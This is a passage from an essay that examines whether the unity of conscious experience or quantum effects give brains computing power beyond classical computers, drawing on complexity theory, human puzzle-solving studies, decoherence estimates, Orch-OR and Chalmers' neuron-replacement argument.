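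Gómez-Emilsson proposes the better test of replacing the corpus callosum, which joins the brain's hemispheres, with synthetic neurons that do the same job. If the person's experience then stopped being unified, he argues, passing information between the hemispheres could not have been what unified it. To test whether binding makes tasks easier, researchers would need to measure how well the person did on tasks that need both hemispheres. If the synthetic neurons carried the same signals and performance still dropped, something other than those signals must have been helping. If performance stayed the same, the experiment would give no evidence that unity helps beyond what the signals do.

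### The hard version of visual search

Finding an object in a scene can be computationally hard. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (Tsotsos, 1989) compares two versions of the task. In the *task-directed* version, knowledge of the target guides the search. Someone looking for a red apple among 20 pieces of fruit needs to check each piece at most once, and 40 pieces take at most twice as long. In the *bottom-up* version, the search can't use any knowledge of the target. Tsotsos proved this version NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from not knowing which pixels belong together as an object.

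Rensink (1989) gave a simpler proof in *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match*. He compares a target picture with an image pixel by pixel and gives each pixel two scores. The match score is the sum of the products of corresponding measurements, and the difference score is the sum of the gaps between them. The task is to decide whether some set of pixels has a total match score above one threshold and a total difference score below another. The pixels need not be adjacent, because part of the object may be hidden.

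Suppose three pixels have match scores of 5, 4 and 3 and difference scores of 4, 3 and 2. The total match must be at least 7 and the total difference at most 5. Starting with the best-matching pixel fails, because adding either of the others makes the difference too large. The second and third pixels together meet both conditions exactly. Three pixels give only eight sets to try, but the number of sets grows as 2^*n* for *n* pixels.

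This is the *knapsack problem* in another form. A hiker has to choose items with a total value above one limit and a total weight below another, and the general problem is NP-complete. Rensink turns each item into a pixel. For an item with a value of 3 and a weight of 2, the image has the measurements 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the target has 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The three shared 1s give a match of 3, and the last two places give a difference of 2. A method that solved every case of the visual problem efficiently would therefore solve the hiker's problem efficiently too.

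Rensink's conversion isn't efficient when the numbers are large. A value of 10^30 takes only 31 digits to write, but the corresponding pixel would need 10^30 measurements. Allowing larger measurements fixes this. For example, if both pictures have the measurements 3 and 2, the match is 9 + 4 = 13 and the difference is zero. Every whole number is the sum of at most four squares, so four measurements are enough for any value, and a fifth measurement, which is zero in the target, can supply the weight.

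The repaired proof relies on pixels that can hold enormous numbers, which the cells of an eye can't hold. If each pixel has a single brightness from 0 to 255, a computer can go through the pixels one at a time and record the best total match so far for every possible total difference. An image of 10,000 pixels has about 2.5 million possible totals, so this takes roughly 25 billion steps. That is a lot for one search, but the number of steps grows only as the square of the number of pixels.

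Kube (1991), in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, objected to Tsotsos's argument because the problem has solutions that don't take exponential time. Tsotsos answered that these solutions need components with no counterpart in the brain and that their running times don't resemble human ones. He also meant to rule out such shortcuts. If a searcher can only propose a set of pixels and learn whether it is right, the worst case does require trying nearly all 2^*n* sets.

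But in that case quantum binding wouldn't help much. For 10,000 pixels, the best quantum method would still need about 2^5,000 steps. Tsotsos more sensibly concludes that brains don't solve this problem at all. For example, people looking at the night sky don't check every possible set of stars to see whether it forms a hexagon.

Tsotsos also explains how a brain could make the task easier. It can search a coarse version of the image before looking at the details, and it can attend to part of the scene and ignore features that don't matter for the task. It can also consider only compact regions. For an image of *n* pixels, this reduces the number of candidates from 2^*n* to about *n*^1.5, so an image of 10,000 pixels has about a million candidates instead of 2^10,000. These shortcuts sometimes miss a scattered or unusual object, and the brain then has to try something slower.

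A robot can use all these shortcuts, so Tsotsos's results don't show that bound minds have an advantage. Treisman and Gelade thought the brain also joins colours to shapes by attending to a place. If they were right, the same process makes visual search manageable and binds features, and neither requires more than classical computation.

Some cognitive scientists treat this as a general rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes the "P-cognition thesis", which holds that cognitive functions are limited to those computable in polynomial time, and lists Tsotsos among its advocates. If the thesis is true, people have no cognitive ability that an efficient classical computer lacks. But its advocates use it to decide which theories of the mind to consider, so it isn't independent evidence against the claim about computational power.

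### An NP-hard model of consciousness

Ruairidh Battleday, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested applying complexity theory to consciousness itself in a 2022 talk called "Towards an NP-hard model of consciousness". His abstract is in *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022), the booklet for a conference at Stanford. He starts from the theory that a brain models its own attention and represents the result inaccurately, which creates the illusion that people call consciousness. He asks which complexity class each of these processes belongs to, and whether a brain could carry them out.

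Battleday is looking for conditions under which a system could be conscious and still run on a computer, though the title may suggest that this is impossible. He notes that many of the transformations involved in perception and thought can be shown to be NP-hard. They could still run on a computer, since classical machines routinely solve small instances of NP-hard problems.

Modelling one's own attention could be NP-hard. Suppose that each item in a scene has some importance and takes up some of a limited memory. Choosing the most important set that fits is the knapsack problem again, and a brain that always predicted its own best choice would have to solve it. But a brain might just take the most important items in order until its memory was full. To model its own attention, it would then need to model only this rule, which is easy to compute. Battleday assumes that the brain's model of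 its attention is inaccurate, so there is little reason to expect the brain to solve the hard version.

At the same conference, Arthur Juliani of Microsoft Research examined three theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, and the abilities they associate with it. He found that all three link consciousness to general intelligence, and that deep learning systems had begun to include key parts of each. If these theories are right about what consciousness is for, classical computers can already perform some of its functions.

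### How well people solve hard puzzles

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once. It is NP-hard, and a map of 120 cities has far more possible routes than the observable universe has atoms. People still seem good at it. Dry, Lee, Vickers and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, timed people on maps with 10 to 120 cities and found that solution time grew linearly or almost linearly with the number of cities. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) reports that people's routes are within 10 per cent of the shortest length.

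These results don't show that people solve an NP-hard problem in linear time, because a route that is 10 per cent too long doesn't solve the problem of finding the shortest one. *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* notes that finding a nearly optimal answer may not require solving an NP-complete problem. For cities on a flat map it doesn't, because theorists proved in the 1990s that a classical computer can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest route in polynomial time.

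The linear timing is also less surprising given that a person has to draw a line to every city. Even someone who didn't think at all would take about twice as long with twice as many cities.

In the largest experiment so far, reported in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 million routes from 1,107 people, using 150,000 maps with 10 to 24 cities each. The routes were again about 10 per cent too long on average, and they got worse as the number of cities rose, even though people took more time. People spent much longer at the first city than at later ones, apparently to plan the route.

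Yan and colleagues also tested whether classical programs would produce similar routes. One of these, the Elastic Net, starts with a small ring in the middle of the map. Each city pulls on the nearest part of the ring, while tension keeps the ring short, until the ring passes through all the cities. Another, a neural network, reads the positions of the cities and repeatedly picks the next city to visit. The researchers first trained it on the shortest routes and then rewarded it for finding short routes of its own. For each new map, it generated 100 routes and kept the best.

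The researchers scored each program's resemblance to people from 0 to 1:

| Source of the route | Resemblance to human routes |
|---|---|
| Neural network, best of 100 routes | 0.600 |
| Elastic Net | 0.593 |
| The shortest route | 0.592 |
| A randomly chosen person | 0.547 |
| Always going to the nearest unvisited city | 0.447 |

The network's routes resembled people's routes more closely than a randomly chosen person's did, partly because individuals vary. A network trained directly on human routes also scored 0.600 with its best search method. This shows that a classical program can produce routes of this kind without any special form of computation, though it doesn't prove that people use the same method as the network.

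People plan routes much worse when they can't rely on the shape of the map. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, participants planned routes through 50 cities marked in two colours. Travelling between cities of different colours added a penalty of twice the distance between them. Errors ranged from 3 to 32 per cent, and several people just tried to change colour as rarely as possible. This suggests that much of people's skill at planning routes comes from seeing clusters of cities and then refining a rough route around them, which helps only with some kinds of problem.

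Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, compared three NP-complete puzzles. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so guesses would have been right about half the time. In the logic puzzle, people had to decide whether some setting of the switches would turn on all the lights.

| Puzzle | Size | Time allowed | Correct answers |
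|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle | 5 switches | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Is there a route this short? | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

Five switches have only 32 possible settings, and six items have only 64 possible selections. Given more time, a person with pen and paper could try them all, and a computer could do so in far less than a thousandth of a second.

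On average, people also made more mistakes on the instances that are hard for computers, even though they spent longer on them. If a puzzle has very few constraints, almost any attempt satisfies them, and if it has too many, they soon conflict. The hardest puzzles lie in between, where a random instance has about an even chance of having a solution.

The authors of *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, an earlier study of the knapsack problem, found a similar pattern.

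In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, people solved knapsack problems less often when they had to choose more items by trial and error. Once someone has found those items, they can get the best answer by filling the rest of the knapsack with whatever offers the most value for its weight.

People fall further behind classical programs as NP-hard problems grow, whereas they should pull further ahead if bound minds had an advantage on these problems. Concorde, the program that Yan and colleagues used to find the shortest routes, has found exact solutions for maps with up to 85,900 cities. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) concludes that brains can't solve difficult instances of NP-hard problems. It also mentions a proof that five of Nintendo's largest video game series are NP-hard. Children can finish these games because the proof concerns levels of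 unlimited size, and the levels on sale are small and designed for people to complete.

Pearce could reply that puzzles test the wrong ability. In his 2010 abstract, he describes logical and mathematical reasoning as the work of a "slow, brittle virtual machine" that runs on top of the brain's quantum computer. This reply is reasonable for the logic puzzle but less convincing for maps, where people seem to rely on vision and still do no better than classical programs.

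### Pearce's prediction about robots

Pearce predicted that classical robots would never do complex real-world tasks efficiently. To support this, he used the example of vertebrates, writing that they effortlessly navigate hostile environments in ways that would leave the fastest classical supercomputer "grinding away until Doomsday".

A classical program can match *n* colours to *n* shapes by giving each object a tag made of numbers. Suppose the apple's tag is (1, 0) and the pear's is (0, 1), and that the program attaches (1, 0) to red and (0, 1) to green. To find the pear's colour, it multiplies the pear's tag by each colour's tag, place by place, and adds the results. Red scores 0 and green scores 1, so the pear is green. Matching every shape takes *n*² comparisons. Even if each tag has *n* numbers, the total work grows only as *n*³, so this kind of feature binding is in P.

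Language models can bind features in text in a broadly similar way. Their *attention* mechanism compares lists of numbers that represent the words, and draws most heavily on the words that match best. Given the text "Ann has a red apple and Ben has a green pear", a model can therefore output the colour of Ben's fruit. The network in Yan and colleagues' experiment also uses attention to choose the next city, while a separate rule stops it from choosing a city twice.

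Tags can also explain how such systems make mistakes. If the pear's tag were (0.8, 0.6), a search for the apple's colour would give red a score of 1 and green 0.8, and a little noise could reverse the order. Programs that describe pictures can mix up features in this way, especially in crowded scenes. But Treisman and Schmidt's viewers also mixed up features, and they presumably had bound experiences. Such errors are a sign of weak feature binding, but we can't tell from them whether a system has phenomenal binding. Better tags or a second look at each object could reduce the errors without any change in the physics.

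Ordinary phones now recognise hands in photographs, using chips that pass signals from one component to the next. Recognising an object therefore doesn't require information to come together instantaneously, even if experiencing it does. Gómez-Emilsson had thought that recognising one's hand as a hand did require this.

Driverless taxis are a more direct test of Pearce's prediction. They carry passengers through city traffic using digital computers that work out, many times a second, which position, speed and direction belong to which cyclist. This complex real-world task requires binding in the broad sense Pearce used in 2010, which included feature binding, so his prediction was wrong in this case.

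Pearce could fairly object that driving on mapped roads is too narrow a task, since an animal in a forest has to cope with far more variety. But the prediction then needs a list of tasks that require phenomenal binding, drawn up before robots attempt them. Otherwise, whenever a robot did a task, someone could say that the task hadn't required binding after all. Pearce also believes that the roundworm *C. elegans* has no unified mind and that a classical model can describe it adequately. Yet the worm finds food and avoids danger, so by his own account at least some animals survive in a hostile environment without phenomenal binding.

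He could also make the weaker claim that binding saves resources. A driverless car's computers use far more power than a human brain, and a child needs far fewer examples than most learning programs do. But nobody has traced these large differences to phenomenal binding. Brains also have much denser wiring than chips, and they keep memory and processing close together. As with the energy that fields might save, a fixed saving wouldn't move any task into a different complexity class.

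If robots remain clumsy in unfamiliar kitchens, that won't be good evidence for the claim about power either. They may have poor hands or too little practice, and a better program may fix the problem. Their failure would be stronger evidence if the human advantage met the standard Aaronson and Chen set for quantum devices, by growing with the task and disappearing when someone disrupted only the proposed binding mechanism.

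A robot's success counts against the claim about power but leaves the claim about realisation open. Pearce can consistently say that a driverless taxi that never confuses two cyclists binds features well but experiences nothing. A functionalist can say that a car with the right internal organisation would experience the street as one scene, but would have to argue for this from the organisation, not the driving record. Failure is just as uninformative about experience, since a newborn baby can't cross a road or match colours to shapes on request, yet few people would conclude that the baby's experience is a scatter of unconnected pieces.

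## Whether the brain keeps quantum states that could compute

Quantum physics can give a brain extra computing power only if the brain's superpositions last long enough for something to act on them. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that they last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds and concluded that thinking is a classical process. His opponents reply either that he examined the wrong superpositions or that even such short times are enough.

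### A million ions in two places

A resting neuron has a voltage of about −0.07 volts across its membrane. When it fires, channels open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises to about +0.03 volts. Tegmark calculated that roughly a million ions cross the membrane of a typical long nerve fibre. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each of these ions would be in a superposition of two positions about 10 nanometres apart, one inside the cell and one outside.

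One collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to destroy this superposition. The molecule's path after the collision depends on where the ion is, so it records the ion's position. How precisely it does so depends on the molecule's quantum wavelength, which is about 0.03 nanometres at body temperature. This is about 300 times smaller than the distance between inside and outside, so the record easily distinguishes the two.

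A single ion collides about once every 10^-14 seconds, so among a million ions the first collision comes after about 10^-20 seconds. That one collision is enough to destroy the superposition, because the ions in it are either all inside or all outside, so a collision that reveals where one ion is also reveals where the rest are.

Tegmark's figures are rough, and different assumptions about the nerve fibre would change them by a few powers of ten. This hardly matters, because even an imaginary neuron that fired by letting in a single ion would lose its superposition after about 10^-14 seconds, while real neurons take at least 10^-4 seconds to fire.

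Tegmark also considered microtubules, the protein tubes in which Penrose and Hameroff locate consciousness. He imagined a kink, a point where the tube's electrical polarity reverses, in a superposition of two positions along the tube. The kink has a charge of nearly a thousand electrons and pulls on nearby ions differently depending on where it is, so the superposition lasts only about 10^-13 seconds. The kink takes about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to travel along even a short tube.

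He added that a better-protected quantum system elsewhere in the brain would not make consciousness quantum. If experiences correspond to patterns of neural firing, the system would have to interact with neurons to affect experience, and they would immediately decohere it. This is a good argument against quantum experience on that assumption, but a weaker one against quantum computing. A laboratory quantum computer also decoheres when someone reads out the answer, but only after it has finished the quantum computation.

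### The microtubule theory's reply

*Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, defends Penrose and Hameroff's theory of *orchestrated objective reduction* (Orch-OR). According to the theory, each molecule of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, can be in a superposition of two shapes, and many tubulins can share one quantum state. The two shapes put mass in slightly different places, so they curve space-time differently. Penrose proposes that this difference makes the superposition unstable, so it collapses by itself, sooner when more mass is involved. Hagan and colleagues put the collapse time at half a second for a billion tubulins, from perhaps a thousand neurons.

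This can happen only if ordinary decoherence doesn't destroy the state first. Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and resting, but Orch-OR doesn't use those superpositions or the kink he modeled. They adapted his formula to a tubulin molecule that changes shape, accounted for how water weakens electrical forces, and got a decoherence time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

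Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the distance assumed between the two superposed positions. In the formula, doubling this distance halves the decoherence time. Tegmark used the diameter of a microtubule, 24 nanometres. Hagan and colleagues used roughly the width of an atomic nucleus, which is about ten million times smaller. This accounts for seven of the eight or nine powers of ten by which their result exceeds his. *Quantum Models of Mind* repeated the calculation with Hagan's figure for the polarity of tubulin but distances like Tegmark's, and got only 10^-10 seconds.

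The smaller distance may well be right for Orch-OR, but it makes it harder for the superposition to influence the neuron. The superposition lasts because the two shapes affect their surroundings in almost the same way. Those surroundings include the rest of the neuron, which the two shapes must affect differently if they are to change when it fires.

Hagan and colleagues suggest that the protein actin alternates between a gel, which would seal off the microtubules while they compute, and a liquid, which would let the result out. They estimate that the gel could extend coherence to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second by ordering the water around a bundle of microtubules. They also suggest that a supply of energy could counter decoherence, as it does in a laser. But a laser's energy supply only keeps its light waves in step, whereas a quantum computer has to preserve whatever superposition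 its last operation produced.

Critics of Tegmark's formula rightly object that it implies coherence lasts less time as a system gets colder, whereas cooling real quantum devices makes coherence last longer. However, Tegmark derived the formula for ions moving freely in warm fluid, so its failure near absolute zero doesn't show that it fails at 37 °C.

Bell (2023), in *Cooling down and waking up*, proposes that the brain cools itself. In a gravitational-wave detector, engineers measure a mirror's jitter and apply a force that cancels it, so that this one motion behaves as if the mirror were extremely cold. Bell suggests that loops between the thalamus and the cortex do the same for columns of about a hundred neurons, and that consciousness switches on when the columns become cold enough to share a quantum state. He predicts that magnetic resonance thermometry could detect the cold states.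 The prediction is welcome, but quietening one motion of a column wouldn't stop the collisions between water molecules and ions that Tegmark's calculation is about.

### Pearce's refresh rate

Pearce instead accepts Tegmark's figures. He treats them as a prediction about the mind's "refresh rate", in which each brief superposition is something like one frame of a film. A spike in a neuron's voltage lasts about a millisecond, so it would span 10^10 frames if each lasted 10^-13 seconds, and 10^17 if each lasted 10^-20 seconds.

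Pearce's frames don't add up to one long quantum computation, because amplitudes can cancel only if the qubits stay coherent from one step to the next, as with the two Hadamard gates. Each frame can pass definite outcomes on to the next, as a classical computer does, but any quantum speed-up has to happen within a single frame.

Light travels about 3 picometres in 10^-20 seconds, roughly a thirtieth of the width of an atom, so no neuron can affect another in that time. In 10^-13 seconds, light travels 30 micrometres, about the size of a neuron's cell body.

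This is also a problem for Pearce's account of binding. For two neurons a centimetre apart to become entangled, something has to reach both of them, and even light takes 3 × 10^-11 seconds to travel that far. Billions of the shortest frames pass in that time. If the neurons were still entangled from earlier interactions, that entanglement would have to survive much longer than the decoherence time Pearce accepts. He can't appeal to entanglement that has already spread into the surroundings, because he regards that spread as unbinding.

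### What a quantum algorithm needs besides a superposition

Even if a brain kept superpositions for long enough, it would also need controlled operations to run a quantum algorithm. In a controlled operation, the state of one qubit determines what happens to another. A controlled-NOT gate, for instance, flips the second qubit only when the first is 1. If the first qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and the second starts at 0, the gate leaves them entangled, in a superposition of both being 0 and both being 1. An algorithm such as the one for factoring combines many operations so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. Water molecules bumping into a protein also create entanglement, but nothing arranges these collisions so that wrong answers cancel.

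The operations also have to be accurate. A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking the majority. *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) points out that this method doesn't work for qubits, because no process can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring a qubit disturbs it. Engineers instead spread one qubit's state over several entangled qubits and measure joint properties that reveal an error without revealing the state.

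The computer scientists Aharonov and Ben-Or proved in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* that this can make a quantum computation of any length reliable, as long as the chance of error per step is below a fixed threshold. The extra qubits and time needed grow only slowly with the size of the computation. An earlier version, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, estimated the threshold at about one in a million, and later schemes have raised it to around one in a hundred.

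If a step in a quantum computation takes a hundredth of the decoherence time, the chance that decoherence spoils it is about one in a hundred. Tegmark estimates that decoherence in microtubules takes 10^-13 seconds. To keep the risk that low, each step would have to finish within 10^-15 seconds, which is faster than atoms vibrate within a molecule. Hagan and colleagues estimate 10^-4 seconds, which would allow a microsecond per step. If their estimate is right, decoherence doesn't rule out quantum computing in microtubules.

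Proponents of quantum computation in microtubules would still need to find the operations that correct errors. They suggest that computation runs along the columns of tubulin while error correction runs around the tube in spirals. This idea describes the geometry but not what would detect or undo an error. Litt and colleagues think such a contrived scheme is unlikely to have evolved. That is plausible but not conclusive, since cells have evolved elaborate ways to repair DNA.

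### When noise makes a quantum computer easy to simulate

In *Polynomial Simulations of Decohered Quantum Computers*, Aharonov and Ben-Or showed when a noisy quantum device is no more powerful than a classical computer with random bits. In their model, each qubit has some chance of collapsing to a definite state at each step, which cuts its entanglement with the others. Their classical program simulates the device by keeping a separate table for each cluster of entangled qubits. A gate between two clusters merges their tables, and a collapse removes one qubit from its cluster. The program is fast as long as the clusters stay small.

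Suppose one two-qubit gate acts at each step and every qubit has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing. At most two qubits join the entangled group each time and a fifth of the group drops out, so the group levels off at about ten qubits, even if the machine has a billion. A table for ten qubits has 4^10 entries, or about a million, which is easy to handle.

In general, if only a few gates act at a time in a quantum computer, a classical computer can simulate it with polynomial slowdown at any constant, nonzero noise level. The group of entangled qubits may be large if the noise is weak, but it stops growing.

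Neurons work in parallel, however, and a machine that applies gates to all its qubits at once can create entanglement as fast as noise destroys it. Aharonov and Ben-Or proved that the simulation is efficient for such machines when the collapse rate is above a fixed threshold, which they found to be less than 97 per cent per step. In computer experiments with random circuits, the threshold was about 63 per cent, or about 50 per cent when the qubits were in a line and gates acted only on neighbours.

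If an operation in a microtubule took 10^-12 seconds and coherence lasted 10^-13 seconds, each qubit would have about a 99.995 per cent chance of collapsing during the operation, well above the limit. If the operation took only 10^-14 seconds, the chance would be about 10 per cent, which is too high for known methods of error correction but too low for this proof to apply. These results don't settle whether a classical computer could still simulate such a machine efficiently.

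### Short circuits can still be hard

A quantum computation lasting only a few steps can still be hard to simulate on a classical computer. König and Tomamichel (2026), in *Parallel classical simulation of noisy shallow circuits*, describe a result by Terhal and DiVincenzo about a circuit with only three layers of gates. No classical algorithm can exactly reproduce its output distribution in polynomial time, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes a problem that quantum circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and whose answers are easy to check. The problem is hard for classical computers if certain lattice problems are hard. The quantum circuits use gates that act on any number of qubits at once.

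A brief period of coherence therefore doesn't show that a brain has no quantum advantage. Whether it has one also depends on the noise during that period and the arrangement of the qubits. König and Tomamichel studied qubits in a line, each with a fixed chance of being randomised before every layer. With four layers and a chance of one half, noise completely separates neighbouring qubits at about one place in 16. This breaks the line into short pieces, which a classical computer can simulate in parallel.

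A brain is three-dimensional, so breaking a few links in it leaves many other routes. *Quantum advantage with noisy shallow circuits in 3D* (2019) shows that a three-dimensional quantum circuit can keep an advantage over classical circuits despite noise. But the advantage is that it needs fewer layers, and König and Tomamichel point out that classical computers can still solve the same problem in polynomial time.

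An animal might still benefit from using fewer layers, since each layer of neurons takes time. A classical circuit whose output depends on a billion inputs needs at least 30 layers if every gate has two inputs, but the minimum falls to three if every gate has a thousand inputs, as many neurons do. A quantum circuit may therefore not save many layers.

### BPP or BQP

If Tegmark is roughly right, whatever a brain can solve in polynomial time is in BPP. Neurons would lose coherence long before they affected each other, and a classical computer could reproduce their behaviour by treating the remaining quantum effects as random noise. To solve problems in BQP that aren't in BPP, a brain would need lasting coherent states, accurate controlled operations on them and a way to pass the results to neurons. There is no good evidence for any of the three in neurons. It is therefore reasonable to place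 the brain in BPP, though this is a conclusion from physics and not a theorem.

Litt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at how brains work. They compare explaining thought by quantum physics to explaining bird flight by the atomic bonds in feathers rather than by the feathers' shape and stiffness. Measuring the time of a neuron's spikes to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in them. Even in barn owl hearing, one of the most precise systems known, the timing is accurate only to microseconds.

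Litt and colleagues also see no sign that people can do what quantum computers are good at, such as factoring huge numbers. Consistent with this, people fall behind classical programs on route-planning and knapsack puzzles as the puzzles grow. This doesn't rule out a quantum process that helps with something nobody has tested, but such a process would have to be useful at the problem sizes animals deal with. In an example from Litt and colleagues, a quantum algorithm takes 9,000 × *n*^7 steps and a classical one takes 2^*n*, so the classical algorithm is faster for every size from 2 to 53.

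Their objection to microtubules is that nearly all plant and animal cells contain them, including those of carrots. If microtubules give people quantum minds, the theory has to explain why they don't do the same for carrots. Hagan and colleagues could answer that neurons organise their microtubules differently, but they would need to say which difference matters.

### What experiments have found

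To support quantum binding, experimenters would have to show that coherent states in neurons affect firing, join separate neurons and match what a person experiences. Nobody has come close to showing all of this, though supporters of quantum theories cite effects found in several experiments.

In 2024, Babcock and colleagues studied how microtubules absorb and emit ultraviolet light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that fluoresces. When many tryptophans are close together, they can share a single packet of light energy and release it faster than one could alone, an effect called *superradiance*. The researchers simulated networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans and measured the fluorescence of real proteins in solution. Microtubules re-emitted about 18 per cent of the light they absorbed, compared with about 11 per cent for separate tubulin molecules.

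This is decent evidence that warm proteins can share energy coherently. It isn't evidence of computing power, because a packet of energy shared among *n* molecules can be described with only *n* amplitudes, one for each molecule that might have it, while a general state of *n* qubits needs 2^*n*. That is why ordinary computers could simulate such large networks. The experiment also involved no neurons, and a protein glowing more brightly in a test tube is very little evidence about how experience is unified.

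In the same year, Khan and colleagues, including Michael Wiest, tested whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. They gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. The effect was large, but other laboratories need to repeat it.

The result fits Orch-OR, which implies that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. It also fits a classical explanation, since microtubules carry materials around the cell and a drug that changes them could change how neurons respond to the gas. Litt and colleagues add that good experimental evidence supports the view that anaesthetics act on ion channels. Even if microtubules were essential for consciousness, this would not show that they were in a quantum state.

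An experiment on xenon, also an anaesthetic, comes closer to showing a specifically quantum effect. Xenon's isotopes are almost identical chemically, but the nuclei of some have *spin*, a quantum property that makes them behave like tiny magnets. Li and colleagues reported in 2018 that mice needed roughly 40 per cent more xenon to lose their righting reflex when its nuclei had spin. If this difference is real, ordinary chemistry can't easily explain it. But it would not imply that distant neurons share a quantum state, because nuclear spin can affect a chemical reaction between two molecules. The experiment is worth repeating with more animals and in other species.

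In 2022, Kerskens and López Pérez claimed to have found signs of entanglement in living human brains. They used an MRI scanner to look for signals from groups of proton spins in the brain's water, and found bursts that followed the heartbeat. They argued that if a brain process had entangled these spins, the process itself must be quantum. The argument works only if the signals show entanglement, which they did not measure directly. Physicists can explain similar signals classically, by the magnetic field the protons jointly produce. So the bursts may reflect changes in the tissue with each heartbeat, and there is little reason yet to connect them with binding.

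In 2025, Feder and colleagues turned a yellow fluorescent protein, which biologists use to label cells, into a qubit. They controlled its spin with lasers and microwaves and kept it coherent for about 16 microseconds at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They also detected its spin signal in living bacteria at room temperature. So nothing about proteins in general rules out quantum control. But the researchers supplied the lasers and microwaves, and a neuron would need its own equivalent.

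### Three tests that could change the picture

Pearce proposes looking directly for interference in neurons. Experimenters would grow a network of neurons in a dish and train it to recognise several inputs. They would use ordinary recordings to identify the neurons that fire together for each input. They would then use an interferometer, a device that recombines the parts of a superposition, to check whether those neurons enter superpositions that last less than a femtosecond.

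Pearce predicts that the superpositions will involve all the neurons that fire together for an object and no others. If there is no interference, his theory is false. If there is interference among a random assortment of neurons, it is probably noise, and his account of binding also fails.

Even that result might have an ordinary explanation. Ions cross the membranes of firing neurons, so brief superpositions of those ions could occur in the same neurons without linking them together. A better test would look for entanglement between the neurons and check whether it disappears when the network stops recognising the object.

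The experiment is also far beyond present technology, as Pearce says. Physicists in Vienna have recently shown interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, but the clusters fly through a vacuum, where they hardly touch anything, while a living neuron has to stay warm and wet.

Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and colleagues including Christof Koch proposed a different test in 2024, which would entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer. They conjecture that a conscious experience occurs whenever a superposition forms, and that a larger entangled system has a richer experience. If they are right, the person's experience should expand to include states of the computer, and she could report the change.

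This would be striking, but it needs a careful control. Entanglement alone can't change the probability of anything she says, according to the no-communication theorem, so the link would have to act physically on her brain. But a classical signal might produce the same report. Researchers would have to compare a coherent link with one that acts on her brain in the same way but destroys coherence, without telling her which was on. They would first have to find something in the brain that stays coherent long enough to connect to.

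The essay in FQxI's contest proposes a way to compare many theories of binding at once. Researchers would build a large database of people's reports of their experience and their brain activity at the same moment. They would calculate which pieces of information should belong together under each theory, then compare the results with the reports. The database could also test classical theories such as synchronised firing. Even if nobody could predict the exact contents of an experience, the comparison would count against a theory that predicted a simple experience whenever people reported a complex one.

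The essay cites an estimate that measuring or simulating a whole human brain at the level of neurons is 20 to 40 years away. Theories that need only a map of neural activity could be put to the test sooner than those that depend on quantum states. But the essay also notes that reports become less reliable as researchers alter the brain, because the parts that produce speech might keep describing a unified experience after the unity had gone. The database could also fail to distinguish between two theories in which different physical processes join the same information. If synchronised firing and entanglement always involved the same neurons, both theories would fit every report, and researchers would have to find a way to disrupt one process without the other.

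## Whether a simulated mind would be bound

Suppose engineers scan a woman's brain while she sits in a garden, then simulate it on an ordinary computer that controls a robot body. The robot says that it sees a book, hears birds and feels hungry, all at once. If Tegmark is roughly right about how quickly neurons lose quantum coherence, physics allows a classical computer to run this simulation with only a polynomial slowdown. It is still unclear whether anyone would have the unified experience the robot describes.

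### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a simulated mind would have experiences. His principle of *organisational invariance* holds that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain, whatever they are made of. Describing this organisation means listing the system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the present states of the others and on outside inputs.

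Suppose a silicon copy of a person at a basketball game has the same organisation as the person but no experience. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The person's behaviour would never change, but their experience would have to stop, either suddenly at a single replacement or gradually over many.

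If experience stopped suddenly as chips replaced a person's neurons, a surgeon could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron for a chip and back again. Chalmers thinks a law of nature with such a jump in it would be unlike any we know. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, would see tepid pink where the original person saw bright red, and hear a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. Joe would still sincerely say that the players' shirts were dazzling, because his beliefs depend on the same organisation as before. He would be rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never fades.

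The same reasoning applies to binding. Joe's experience might lose its unity instead of growing dim, so that the redness and the roundness of an apple were in separate experiences. If he still insisted that he saw one apple, he would be as badly mistaken as if his experience had dimmed.

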